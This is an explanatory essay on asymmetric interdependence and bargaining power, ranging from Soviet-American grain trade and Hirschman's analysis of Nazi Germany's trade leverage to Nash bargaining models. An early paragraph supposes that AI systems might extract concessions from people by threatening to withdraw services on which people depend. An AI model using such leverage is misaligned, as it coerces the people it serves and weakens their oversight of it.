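# Asymmetric interdependence and bargaining power, from trade between states to human reliance on AI

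## What it means for one party to depend more than another

In asymmetric interdependence, two parties both gain from dealing with each other, but one would lose much more than the other if they stopped. Political scientists, economists and sociologists study such relationships because the party with less to lose can sometimes use this difference to win concessions.

The Soviet Union clearly depended more than the United States on the grain trade between them from 1972 to 1975. The trade gave American farmers a large customer and the Soviet Union grain to feed its livestock. If it had stopped, the American government could have stored the surplus, accepted lower prices at home or sent more food abroad as aid. The basic Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye judged in *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening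 chapter of their 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*, that Washington could therefore use the trade in political bargaining, as long as the American interest groups with a stake in it did not control the policy.

People and AI systems may be entering a relationship of this kind. People rely on AI for a growing share of their work, while AI systems rely on people for electricity, hardware, repairs and legal permission to run. If people came to depend on AI much more than it depended on them, AI systems, or the companies and states that control them, might be able to extract concessions by threatening to withdraw AI services, even while the systems still needed people.

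### Dependence and the volume of trade

A party's dependence is how much it would lose if the relationship ended, after it had found the best replacement it could. The amount the parties trade is a poor measure of this. Suppose a carmaker spends $100 million a year on steel from one mill, and a second mill would sell it the same steel for $101 million. Losing the first mill would cost the carmaker $1 million a year, plus the trouble of switching. Suppose the carmaker also spends $200,000 on a coating that only one firm makes, and its assembly line would stand idle for three months without that coating. It depends far more on the coating firm than on the mill.

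A country that imports all its oil depends more on that trade continuing than a country that imports furs, jewellery and perfume of the same value. Keohane and Nye call a tie "interdependence" only if it has costly effects on both sides, and call other ties "interconnectedness". When they wrote, the United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium. They pointed out that this figure alone did not show that bauxite exporters could hurt the United States, because that also depended on how much time and money substitutes would require.

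In *Interdependence and power* (1980), the political scientist David Baldwin defined dependence as the opportunity cost of breaking a relationship, meaning the value of what a party gives up by leaving it. He thought ordinary people understand this well enough. Someone with a single drugstore within fifty miles feels dependent on it, while someone with ten within walking distance does not feel dependent on any one of them. How much people want the product also matters, so a firm that cornered the market in brussels sprouts would gain little power over anyone. Baldwin noted that the idea was already implicit in writing on trade before Adam Smith. The economist Albert Hirschman made it more precise in 1945 by observing that a country's gain from trade and its dependence on trade are the same quantity.

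Interdependence is mutual dependence, and it can exist even when neither party likes it. Baldwin's example is an arms race. Each side can end it at any time by giving up, but continues because it expects giving up to be worse.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) set out the standard account of how dependence relates to power. He criticized researchers for ranking people by how powerful they were, as if power were a personal trait like height. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so it is meaningless to say that someone has power without saying over whom.

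Emerson's theory starts from A's dependence on B. It rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B can help or hinder, and it falls as those goals become available to A elsewhere. He left open exactly how the two combine. A home builder's dependence on a lender grows with the builder's desire for the house and shrinks with the number of other lenders. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome, and then set the two quantities equal:

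Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A. Two close partners who need each other intensely and equally have great power over each other, but neither has an advantage. Two casual acquaintances may be just as evenly matched with hardly any power over each other. Emerson also expected unequal relations to be unstable, because when the stronger party uses its power, the weaker looks for ways to restore the balance.

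On this account, power is a potential and becomes visible only when A demands something that B does not want to give. It also extends beyond the matter that created it. In Emerson's example, a person who depends on another for love and respect may follow that person into crime.

Baldwin accepted most of this, remarking only that the loss a party would suffer from a break already reflects both of Emerson's variables, the strength of the want and the scarcity of alternatives. But he warned that the equation can become a tautology. If Japan's dependence on Saudi oil means the harm Japan would suffer from losing it, then Saudi Arabia can inflict that harm by definition. Whether Saudi Arabia could use the threat to change Japan's position on the Arab-Israeli dispute is a separate, empirical question. Leverage is this further ability to obtain concessions because the other side fears a break more.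 Getting something by threatening to make the other side worse off is coercion, though the threat may not need to be explicit. Baldwin noted that Japan might adjust its position without any Saudi request, by guessing what the Saudis would like.

He asked writers always to specify who depends on whom, and for what. The United States might need Saudi Arabia for oil, but it did not need Saudi Arabia for arms talks with Moscow. There is no common unit for adding up a country's dependence on others for oil, culture and military protection, so a claim that one country is "more dependent" overall is often impossible to check.

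### Sensitivity and vulnerability

How much a party loses also changes over time. Keohane and Nye use "sensitivity" for the immediate loss from an outside change, before anyone has altered policy, and "vulnerability" for the loss that remains after a country has adjusted as well as it can. If two countries each import 35 percent of their oil, a price rise hurts both equally at first. But if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is much more vulnerable.

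A country can be highly sensitive to a trade and still hold the advantage in it. Soviet purchases sharply raised American grain prices in the early 1970s, but the long-run advantage still lay with the United States. Keohane and Nye concluded that vulnerability is the better guide to bargaining power. Sensitivity gives influence only where rules constrain both sides, or where changing policy quickly would do the injured party too much harm. They called even unequal vulnerability only a first approximation to who will prevail, because a weaker state may care more about the outcome or be more united at home. Their example of a weaker state that cared more is North Vietnam, which the United States failed to coerce.

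Baldwin objected to calling sensitivity a kind of dependence. He argued that English speakers had used "dependence" for relationships that are damaging to break for some four hundred years, and his evidence included a seventeenth-century complaint about relying on foreign countries for hemp. The newer usage blurred the familiar difference between a drinker and an alcoholic. More seriously, it was misleading, because high sensitivity can be a sign of low dependence. The economist Richard Cooper, whose work had popularised the sensitivity idea, had himself pointed out that trade responds strongly to small price changes precisely when buyers can easily switch to home production. Such trade is worth little to them per dollar. Baldwin proposed the term "mutual sensitivity" for the way prices and policies in different countries move together.

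The objection is partly about words, but it also matters in practice. A week of chaos after a sudden interruption may be very weak evidence of how much harm a permanent one would do. But a party that cannot survive that week will never reach the point where the loss becomes easier to manage. The exit cost therefore has to include both the disruption of leaving and the price of the eventual replacement.

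### The commercial peace

Baldwin retells a parable that the English writer Norman Angell told before the First World War. Two men are in a leaky boat far from shore, one rowing and the other bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. Angell concluded that force becomes less useful as people come to depend on one another.

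The commercial peace thesis applies this idea to states, holding that countries that trade heavily with each other are less likely to fight. Montesquieu gave a version of it in 1748. Researchers still dispute the record, and *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri 1996) was an early challenge to the assumption that trade always promotes peace. The parable also leaves out the unequal case, in which the rower has a life jacket and his threat is much easier to believe.

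The older explanation for a commercial peace is that war destroys trade, so states with more trade have more to lose by fighting. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig 2024) cites an estimate by Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor that lost trade raised the cost of the Second World War to the countries fighting it by roughly a third.

Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, argued that this explanation fails because a state that knows its opponent is afraid of losing trade will demand more. In their example, states A and B dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning it all in a war. Fighting would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $40, but only B knows its exact cost. A offers B a share, which B can accept or fight over. Gartzke and colleagues put A's offer at $30, which leaves a 50% chance that B fights. They then add trade worth $10 to each side, which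 a war would destroy. A now cuts its offer to $20, so trade changes the terms of the deal but war remains just as likely.

The arithmetic does not support so strong a conclusion. An offer of $30 earns A $50 on average, while an offer of $40 earns it $52.50, because only a quarter of the possible Bs then fight. With A making its best offer each time, the example comes out like this:

| Who would lose $10 of trade in a war | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
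|---|---|---|
| Neither | $40 | 1 in 4 |
| Both | $40 | None |
| Only B | $35 | 1 in 8 |
| Only A | $45 | 1 in 8 |

Trade lowers the risk of war in every case, but when only one side would suffer from losing the trade, that side pays $5 for the peace. Gartzke and colleagues were right that fear of losing trade invites larger demands, but those demands do not fully offset the reduction in the risk of war.

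Thoenig reaches a similar result in a more general model, in which two leaders negotiate and each knows its own cost of war better than the other does. Each has a reason to understate that cost, since the side that seems to fear war more will have to concede more. Talks sometimes collapse as a result. Let C stand for a country's lost consumption in a war plus any value its leader places on peace for its own sake, and let η (eta) measure how much the leaders do not know about each other. Then:

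Chance of peace = (C of A + C of B)² / η², up to a maximum of 1

Expected concession by A, if peace holds = (C of A − C of B) / 2

The chance of peace between two countries depends on their combined losses if they fought, while the terms they settle on depend on the difference between those losses. Two countries that would each lose 5 percent of their consumption are exactly as likely to stay at peace as a pair that would lose 9 percent and 1 percent, but in the second pair the more dependent country should expect to give up something worth 4 percent of its consumption. There may therefore be a good deal of coercion between unequal partners even when their record is peaceful.

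Gartzke and colleagues preferred another explanation, which James Morrow had also explored in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?* (1999). States often fight because neither can tell how determined the other is, and either can claim more resolve than it has. A state that puts valuable trade or investment at risk shows its resolve, because a bluffer would not take that risk. The other side can then make a realistic offer, and the two can avoid fighting. Gartzke and colleagues cite the Agadir crisis of 1911, when France and Germany were at odds over Morocco. French and British withdrawals from German banks set off a financial crisis that endangered the gold standard, on which all three countries relied. Germany gave way in November.

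Inequality weakens this mechanism too. A party that would lose little from a break can cause one even if it is bluffing, so doing so reveals little about its resolve. The more dependent party can send a much more convincing signal, but only by wrecking its own position. Gartzke and colleagues' other case is the Suez crisis of 1956, in which the United States sold pounds and threatened to keep Britain from its reserves at the International Monetary Fund, and Britain ordered a ceasefire in Egypt. Gartzke and colleagues read the sales as a signal of American resolve, though they concede that the United States might never have used force. It seems simpler to say that Britain had more to fear from a run on the pound than the United States did, which makes Suez a case of leverage.

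In Mark Crescenzi's model in *Economic Exit, Interdependence, and Conflict*, the threat to end economic ties becomes a useful but limited bargaining tool once the cost of exit exceeds what at least one of the two states will endure. The model then predicts less serious conflict but more low-level conflict, as states press their demands by economic and diplomatic means.

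## How trade creates dependence

A threat to end trade works only if ending it would hurt the party being threatened. In chapter II of *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman explained where that harm comes from and how a government can deliberately increase it. The book's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with the small states of central and southeastern Europe. Hirschman, who came from a Jewish family in Berlin and left for Paris two months after Hitler took power (Alacevich 2024, *Economic Responses to Nazi Aggression in Europe*), wrote the book at Berkeley in 1941 and 1942.

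### The supply effect and the influence effect

Trade can strengthen a state by supplying goods that are useful for war, which Hirschman called the supply effect. For example, a state that exports toys and imports copper gets a metal its army badly needs in exchange for goods the army cannot use. The supply effect also helps the state's diplomats, because other governments have more reason to fear a war with a well-supplied opponent. This source of power would disappear if war were impossible.

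War may also cut off the imports, so Hirschman expected a government that relied on the supply effect to stockpile materials, protect its sea routes and move its trade toward neighbours and countries it could control. The economist Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, uses "supply effect" for such precautions, and so for a country's efforts to resist foreign pressure in general. Hirschman used the term more narrowly for the added military strength, and saw the precautions as ways to keep that strength once fighting began.

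The influence effect can operate without a threat of war. If country B would suffer from losing its trade with country A, B may grant A military, political or economic favours to keep that trade. Hirschman traced this power to every sovereign state's right to stop its trade with any other. As long as governments kept that right, he argued, trade would leave some countries dependent on others even in a world without armies. A stoppage also hurts the country that orders it, so a government seeking influence will try to arrange its trade to make a break much worse for its partners than for itself.

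A single purchase can both supply the buyer with goods it needs and give it influence over the seller. Romanian oil could fuel German tanks, and selling it gave Romanian producers a German customer they did not want to lose. The two aims can also conflict. Buying Bulgarian tobacco at a generous price might give Germany influence over Bulgaria, but it used up money or goods that could have paid for oil.

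### Why the gain from trade is also dependence

Economists measure a country's gain from trade by comparing how well off it is with trade to how well off it would be without it. If trade stopped, the country would lose that gain, which is why Hirschman equated gain with dependence.

Suppose a farming country buys 1,000 tractors a year from one supplier at $10,000 each, and each tractor adds $30,000 to the value of its harvests. The country gains $20 million a year from this trade, and would lose all of it if the supplier stopped selling and nobody else made tractors. If another supplier offered equally good tractors at $12,000, the loss would be only $2 million a year.

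If country A cuts off trade with country B, B will either do without the trade or find another partner, whichever is easier. A government in A that wants influence over B therefore has to make both options hard. Hirschman first asked what makes it hard for B to give up the trade, and then what makes it hard for B to replace A.

The tractor example also shows why a government seeking influence might offer good terms. If the supplier raised its price to $11,500, it would earn an extra $1.5 million a year, but its customer would lose only $500,000 by switching. A supplier that takes most of the gain from trade leaves its customer with little to lose by switching. Hirschman saw that a state pursuing influence should often refuse the best price it could get, and later critics used this conflict between profit and influence to object to his whole theory.

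### What makes trade hard to give up

Hirschman named three factors that make it hard for B to do without its trade with A: B's total gain from the trade, the length and pain of adjusting to its loss, and the vested interests that the trade has created inside B.

Hirschman relied on the economist Alfred Marshall for his account of the total gain from trade. A rich country can sell a poor one tools that the poor country could not make for itself and that greatly increase what its workers produce. The rich country could make most of what it buys in return, or find fair substitutes. Stopping the trade would therefore usually hurt the poor country more. Hirschman concluded that a state seeking influence should trade with poorer countries and sell them things they could not easily get elsewhere.

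The gain from trade does not measure how hard it is to adjust when the trade stops. A country that lost a foreign buyer for its wheat could eat more bread, but a country that lost a buyer for its tobacco could not use the whole crop at home. Hirschman therefore expected adjustment to be hardest where a country's exports differed widely from what it consumed at home, and where workers, land and equipment could not easily move to other uses. Losing a trade worth 2 percent of national income in the long run might reduce income by 10 percent in the first year.

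Vested interests can make the pressure on a government much stronger than the national loss would suggest, because the losses from a break in trade do not fall evenly. Suppose a stoppage would cost a country 1 percent of its income, but nearly all of that would fall on the tobacco growers of one region and the merchants and banks that serve them. Those people would face ruin, so they would press their government to stay on good terms with the buyer. Hirschman compared such groups to a fifth column, the wartime name for an enemy's hidden supporters inside a country. He also expected a foreign government, which can choose whom to buy from, to favour groups that were already powerful.

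### What makes a partner hard to replace

Hirschman's main rule for a country that wants to be hard to replace was to trade with countries that do little foreign trade. In 1938 Germany supplied 52 percent of Bulgaria's imports and bought 59 percent of its exports. The same trade made up only 1.5 percent of Germany's imports and 1.1 percent of its exports.

Both pairs of figures describe the same shipments, but they differ because Germany's imports were about forty times as large as Bulgaria's exports. If the trade had stopped, Bulgaria would have needed new customers for more than half of its exports, while Germany would have needed other sources for a tiny part of its imports. Bulgaria's goods were also replaceable. Tobacco was one of its main exports to Germany, and Greece and Turkey grew the same type.

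Hirschman claimed that power-seeking states tend to direct their trade toward smaller and poorer countries. He tested this by calculating an index of powerful states' preference for countries with little foreign trade, and according to Alacevich, the results supported his claim.

How hard it is for B to replace A also depends on the goods they trade and the terms of sale. B will find it hard to replace A as a customer if few other countries want what B sells, or if A pays more than anyone else. It will find it hard to replace A as a supplier if it has bought specialised machines that need A's spare parts and technicians. A can make switching harder by balancing its trade with B bilaterally, so that B can spend what it earns from A only on A's goods. A can also act as a middleman, selling B's products to other countries and supplying B with goods from elsewhere, so that B never builds the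 direct contacts it would need to manage without A.

### German trade policy in the 1930s

Germany was short of gold and foreign currency in the 1930s, so it traded with southeastern Europe largely through clearing agreements. A Bulgarian tobacco exporter received Bulgarian money from the central bank in Sofia, while Germany credited Bulgaria with marks in an account in Berlin. Bulgaria could generally use those marks only to buy German goods. The table matches this and other German policies to Hirschman's principles.

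| Principle | German policy | Why it made a break harder |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with small, poor countries | Shifted trade toward southeastern Europe | Germany could easily manage without any one of these partners |
| Pay more than other buyers | Bought farm products at prices above the world market | Farmers would earn less from any other customer |
| Encourage production for which there is little other demand | Promoted crops such as oilseeds and fibre plants | New growers had few other buyers at prices that covered their costs |
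| Discourage industry in the partner country | Pressed partners to concentrate on food and raw materials | Farm workers had few other jobs to go to, and the country still needed German manufactures |
| Balance trade with each partner separately | Used clearing agreements | Money earned in Germany had to be spent there |
| Sell goods that need continuing support | Exported specialised machinery and weapons | Buyers needed German parts, ammunition and advice |

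The high prices Germany paid were partly an effect of the exchange rate. Germany kept the official value of the mark well above its real value, so a price in marks converted into a large sum in Bulgarian money. The same rate made German goods expensive, so Bulgaria as a whole gained less than its farmers' receipts suggested. The arrangement was still hard to leave. Once wages and land prices in the exporting regions had adjusted to German prices, farmers could not sell at world prices without a painful loss of income. And when Bulgaria sold more to Germany than it bought, it built up marks that were of little use outside Germany.

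Hirschman thought that a country paying only the ordinary market price still has influence over a partner that would struggle to find another buyer. Paying more than that price increased both the influence and the number of people who wanted the trade to continue.

Germany's policy of keeping its trading partners agricultural affected both how much they gained from trade and how easily they could adjust to losing it. A country without its own machine works could not make some of what it imported, or move workers into those factories if its farm exports collapsed. The policy need not have been a political strategy, because an industrial exporter also has a commercial motive for keeping its customers agricultural.

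### A pattern without a master plan

Hirschman thought the German government had arrived at this pattern only partly through detailed planning. He attributed much of the coherence of its policies to experiment, with officials keeping what worked. Before the war, he had argued that bilateral trade and currency controls were not peculiar to dictatorships. According to Alacevich, Hirschman observed that Fascist Italy was among the last countries to adopt exchange controls and that Britain played a crucial part in spreading bilateral agreements.

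Hirschman argued more broadly that even innocent trade can create this kind of power. Large countries buy from small ones, and industrial countries from agricultural ones, for ordinary commercial reasons. The resulting leverage may go unused for decades and still be available to a later government with different aims. He thought free trade could be relied on to bring peace only among many countries with similar volumes of trade, similar importance and similarly varied economies, and no such world existed. The chapter covers much less of what a weaker country might do about its position, a failing Hirschman himself criticised in *Beyond asymmetry* in 1978.

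### Whether Germany used its position

At a conference in Bergen, Norway, in August 1939, representatives of small European countries complained to the economist Jacob Viner about trade with Germany. In Viner's account, published the following year and quoted by Alacevich, one after another said that their countries had begun trading with Germany warily and had been satisfied for the first two or three years. Germany then applied growing pressure, at first for better terms of trade and later for some control over their national policy, including a shift in production from manufactures to the food and raw materials Germany needed.

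In Viner's account, Germany offered good terms while its partners could still leave and made demands once leaving had become expensive, which closely fits Hirschman's theory. But the account is a secondhand summary of what delegates said within weeks of the outbreak of war, when they had good reason to think badly of Germany. It also does not show how often their governments gave in.

However, Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, examined archival evidence on Germany's foreign exchange balances with other countries for 1938 to 1940 and found that its trade policies alone had only a small effect. Exploitation generally began with military occupation, and was then massive. In a thesis on Bulgaria, Asenova describes a similar change, from economic benefits that attracted cooperation in the early 1930s to exploitation during the war.

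These findings are strong evidence against the claim that Germany was already draining its smaller partners through trade in peacetime. They are weaker evidence against the theory of the influence effect, which predicts that a state seeking influence will leave its partners a substantial gain. Historians also couldn't tell from a foreign exchange balance whether a government had dropped plans for a textile mill to please Berlin. They would need evidence about particular demands and the replies to them.

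Ritschl's findings count more strongly against the view that German policy created the dependence. Southeastern Europe relied so heavily on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. Once Ritschl adjusted the figures, the regional pattern looked much like that of 1913, twenty years before Hitler came to power.

An article in the journal *Balkan Studies*, *L' europe du sud-est dans la politique economique du troisieme reich (1933-1939)* (1991), notes that Hungary, Romania, Yugoslavia and Bulgaria accepted German terms despite the overvalued mark. Their governments had little choice because the Western powers were not particularly interested in their trade. This supports Hirschman's emphasis on how hard it is to replace a trading partner, but gives German strategy a smaller role. A country can become dependent on one partner because the others have left, even if the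 remaining partner did nothing to drive them away.

### Measuring the concentration of trade

A small country can protect itself by spreading its trade over several partners. Hirschman devised an index to measure how far countries had done so, calculated separately for imports and exports. It is the square root of the sum of the squared shares of each partner:

C = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the percentage of the country's trade that goes to its first partner, s₂ the percentage that goes to its second, and so on for all n partners. A country with a single partner scores 100. One that divides its exports among four partners in shares of 55, 15, 15 and 15 percent scores about 61, while one with four equal partners scores 50:

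√(55² + 15² + 15² + 15²) = √3,700 ≈ 61

√(25² + 25² + 25² + 25²) = √2,500 = 50

Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. In the unequal example, the largest partner takes 55 percent of the trade but contributes 82 percent of the sum under the root. The index also falls as the number of partners grows, and ten equal partners would give a score of about 32.

Germany bought 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports in 1938, which alone put Bulgaria's export index at 59 or more. The index would have been close to 59 if Bulgaria had sold the rest in very small amounts to many countries, and about 72 if it had sold the rest to one other country.

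Eichengreen writes that the book received almost no attention when it appeared. The economist Wolfgang Stolper, however, admired its statistical studies and considered them the heart of the book in a 1946 review that Alacevich cites. The concentration index became popular among trade economists in the early 1960s. Competition authorities now use a version without the square root, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

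As a measure of dependence, the index leaves out most of what chapter II describes. It treats a dollar of wheat that a country could buy anywhere the same as a dollar of medicine that only one firm makes. It does not show whether the main partner is equally dependent on the country. It also leaves out how much a country trades relative to its income. Two countries may both score 61 even if exports make up 3 percent of income in the first and 50 percent in the second, but the second has far more at stake. Modern measures of trade power are designed to include some of this information.

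The index also counts each partner as if it acted alone. If two of the four equal partners in the example agreed to cut off trade with the country jointly, the country would in effect have one partner with 50 percent of its trade and two with 25 percent each. Counting the pair as one partner would raise its score from 50 to 61, about the same as the score of the country with one dominant partner, even though the amounts traded had not changed.

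## How dependence changes a bargain, and when it buys political concessions

When two parties negotiate, the one that would lose more from a break can usually expect worse terms, and bargaining theory offers a way to calculate how much worse. In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), the political scientist Harrison Wagner used this theory to argue, against Hirschman and later writers, that being less dependent on a trading relationship gives a state no special ability to obtain political favours, though it may get more money out of the relationship.

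### The Nash bargaining solution

According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists long thought that the outcome of a two-person bargain depended on a vague quality called "bargaining ability". In 1950, the mathematician John Nash instead assumed that both parties were fully rational and equally skilled, so the outcome could depend only on the possible deals, how much each party valued them, and the parties' fallbacks. A fallback, or disagreement point, is what a party gets if there is no agreement.

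The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(A's payoff − A's fallback) × (B's payoff − B's fallback)

If both parties value every extra dollar equally, each gets its fallback plus half of the gain from agreement:

A's payoff = A's fallback + (total − A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2

Suppose A and B can share 100 if they cooperate, but without a deal A would get 40 and B would get 10. Agreement then creates a surplus of 50. Each gets half of the surplus on top of its fallback, so A gets 65 and B gets 35. The product of their gains is 25 × 25 = 625, compared with 10 × 40 = 400 if they split the 100 evenly.

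If B raises its fallback from 10 to 30, agreement adds only 30 to the two sides' combined fallbacks, and A gets 55 while B gets 45. B's payoff has risen by 10, although B never uses the fallback. A could gain just as much by damaging B's fallback as by improving its own.

At an even split, B would lose 40 from a break and A would lose only 10, so A can demand more. Once A has 65 and B has 35, each would lose 25. B's greater dependence has given A a larger share, but A has no advantage left to demand more. The economist Eric Rasmusen explains the intuition for this kind of result: whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.

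A party's need for money also affects the split. Suppose both fallbacks are zero, A values every dollar equally, and B is so poor that its first few dollars matter far more to it than later ones. If B's satisfaction rises with the square root of its money, the Nash solution gives A about $67 and B about $33. B settles for less because ending up with nothing would be so much worse for it.

### Stalled talks, outside options and patience

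Nash's formula requires a number for each party's fallback, but talks can fail in several ways. The parties may go on disagreeing, one may leave for good, or an outside event such as a coup may end the talks. A party could get a different payoff in each case.

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) examined which fallback payoff belongs in the Nash bargaining formula, using two models in which the parties take turns making offers. The parties want to settle because they dislike waiting in one model, and because talks might break down at any moment in the other. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, but the appropriate fallback depends on which pressure is at work.

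If waiting pushes the parties to settle, the fallback is what each party receives while the talks stall. In a strike, this is the firm's income from selling its inventory and the workers' income from a strike fund. An outside option is what a party would get by leaving for good and dealing with someone else. Economists had often treated outside options as fallbacks in Nash's formula, which can give quite different answers.

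Suppose A and B are bargaining over how to split 100 a year, both are equally patient, and neither earns anything until they agree. They will split the money evenly. Now suppose a third party, C, offers B a deal worth 30 a year. B can threaten to accept it, but A won't believe the threat, because B would be giving up 50 to get 30. The split therefore stays at 50 each. If C offers 60 instead, B would leave unless A matched the offer, so A has to match it. A has no reason to pay more than 60, because B has no better offer.

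Patience is different again. A party's discount rate measures how much less it values a payment for each year it has to wait. When the parties can exchange offers quickly, and neither has income during the talks or a useful outside option, their shares depend on their discount rates:

A's share = B's discount rate / (A's discount rate + B's discount rate)

If A's rate is 5 percent and B's is 15 percent, A gets 75 of the 100. The table shows what several advantages would be worth to B.

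| B's advantage | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Income of 30 a year while talks stall | 35 | 65 |
| An outside option worth 30 a year | 50 | 50 |
| An outside option worth 60 a year | 40 | 60 |
| A discount rate half as high as A's | 33 | 67 |

The earlier example, in which B raised its fallback from 10 to 30, assumed that B could earn the 30 while the talks stalled. If B could earn the 30 only by leaving A for good, B would still receive 35, because the deal with A is already worth more than 30.

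A stockpile and a second supplier therefore protect a country in different ways. A stockpile can improve the terms at once because it lets the country wait. A second supplier limits how bad the terms can get, but doesn't change them if the first supplier already offers a better deal. A country's dependence, which allows for the best replacement, is a better guide to that limit than to the terms the parties will reach. The short-run losses that Keohane and Nye considered a poorer guide to bargaining power can matter a great deal, because they determine who can hold out.

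The split also depends on how delay hurts the parties. In a variant described by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, each party loses a fixed amount for every round without agreement. The party that loses less per round then takes all or nearly all of the gain, even if its loss is only slightly smaller. A risk of sudden breakdown makes the split more even, because it gives both parties a reason to hurry, however patient they are. If A's discount rate is 5 percent and B's is 15 percent, a 20 percent annual risk that talks collapse and leave both with nothing reduces A's share from 75 percent to about 58 percent.

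The result on outside options also depends on the rules of the talks. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. The economist Avner Shaked modeled a market in which a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as a dealer might by hanging up the phone. This model has several possible outcomes, and in some of them the other side believes a party's threat to leave if its offer is refused.

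An outside option can even harm the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. Buyers who value it little can show this by taking longer to reply. If the seller can end the talks and sell on the open market, these buyers have less room to delay. Buyers who value the good highly then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller is worse off.

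### Outside options in the laboratory

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested whether people ignore outside options that are worse than the deal they can expect. They compared two predictions. The first, "split the difference", treats the outside option as a fallback and divides the remaining gain equally. The second, "deal me out", divides the whole amount equally unless one party would do better by leaving, in which case that party gets the value of its outside option. If the total is 100 and only B has an outside option, the predictions for B are:

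| B's outside option | Split the difference | Deal me out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

Deal me out performed well compared with the conventional prediction. This supports the idea that a poor alternative adds little to a party's bargaining power. It is weaker evidence for the strategic reasoning behind that idea, because people who like equal splits but refuse less than they could get elsewhere would behave the same way.

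Later results were less favourable to the theory. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that talks would end, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargainers often wasted some of the available gain. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, when the theory predicted a difference between two situations, behaviour tended to differ in the predicted direction.

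Those experiments left open how people bargain when nobody can enforce the agreement, as is often the case for governments. In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016) adapted both predictions to such agreements, assuming that people keep their word but find it unpleasant to resist a chance to cheat. One of their examples is a hospital that pays to train a doctor, who could then take a job elsewhere. In their experiment, a version of deal me out clearly predicted the results best. In that version, the parties share the money equally unless one of them, given how unpleasant it is to resist temptation, would prefer no deal.

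### Wagner's objection

Wagner assumed that two governments can bargain over everything at stake between them, including money, and that they do not pass up a deal both would prefer. The less dependent government, A, uses its advantage to get better economic terms. In the first example, A gets 65 and B gets 35.

Suppose A now also wants B's vote at the United Nations, and threatens to end the trade if B refuses. A can get the vote only by giving some money back, because it has already used its economic advantage to get as much money as it could. B would still gain from the trade after giving up the vote, but it would also have gained from the trade with less than 35, and it held out for 35 anyway. If A could make B give up something worth another 6 to B, A could have taken that 6 in money.

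Linkage, which means tying an economic exchange to a separate political demand, is therefore worthwhile only if A values the concession more than it costs B. Suppose the vote is worth 10 to A and costs B 6. Trading it increases the total gain by 4, which the Nash solution divides equally. A pays B 8 for the vote, leaving A with 57 in money and B with 43. Counting the vote's value to A and its cost to B, each is 2 better off than before.

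If the vote is worth only 4 to A, there is no deal, because B would want at least 6 for it.

Making B more dependent changes neither result. The table shows how the parties divide the money with and without the vote that is worth 10 to A.

| A's and B's fallbacks | Money without the vote | Money with the vote | Price of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | 65 and 35 | 57 and 43 | 8 |
| 70 and 0 | 85 and 15 | 77 and 23 | 8 |
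| 10 and 40 | 35 and 65 | 27 and 73 | 8 |

In the last row, A is the more dependent party, but it still buys the vote at the same price. Dependence affects how much money A has before it buys any political concessions, but not which concessions are worth buying, as long as a dollar is worth the same to a party however many it has.

Wagner pointed out that any theory of bargaining, not just the Nash solution, would support his conclusion if it assumed that the parties exhaust their opportunities for mutual gain. He also thought that unequal dependence would matter even less with more than two states, though he acknowledged that the theory of such bargains was difficult and controversial.

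Wagner rejected the idea that the high prices Germany paid for Balkan crops could reconcile his argument with Hirschman's. Those prices could be seen as subsidies that bought political influence, which Wagner's theory allows, but Hirschman had insisted that ordinary trade creates influence even without subsidies. Hirschman's book also argued for limiting governments' sovereign control over trade. Wagner found it hard to see why governments should lose that control merely because they might pay each other for favours.

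An optimal tariff is the import tax that benefits a large country most by forcing down the price it pays foreign sellers. Wagner also argued that a state that imposes one gives up any possibility of using its trade for political influence.

Suppose people in A will pay $100 for each tonne of a crop, and farmers in B, who have no other customers, can produce the first tonne for $1, the second for $2, and so on. With free trade, the farmers sell 100 tonnes at $100 each and make a profit of about $5,000. Buyers in A pay exactly what the crop is worth to them, so A would lose nothing if the trade stopped. A's optimal tariff is $50 a tonne. With that tariff, the farmers receive $50 a tonne, sell 50 tonnes and make a profit of about $1,250, while A's government collects $2,500. A would then lose more than the farmers if the trade stopped.

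### When the price leaves leverage unused

Wagner's conclusion depends on A having already taken all the money it could. In most trade, though, competing private firms set prices, and governments don't bargain over them. An exporter usually cannot charge a foreign customer more just because the customer's country would suffer from an embargo on the whole industry. Much of the gain from trade therefore stays with the dependent country, and the exporter's government can threaten to take it away.

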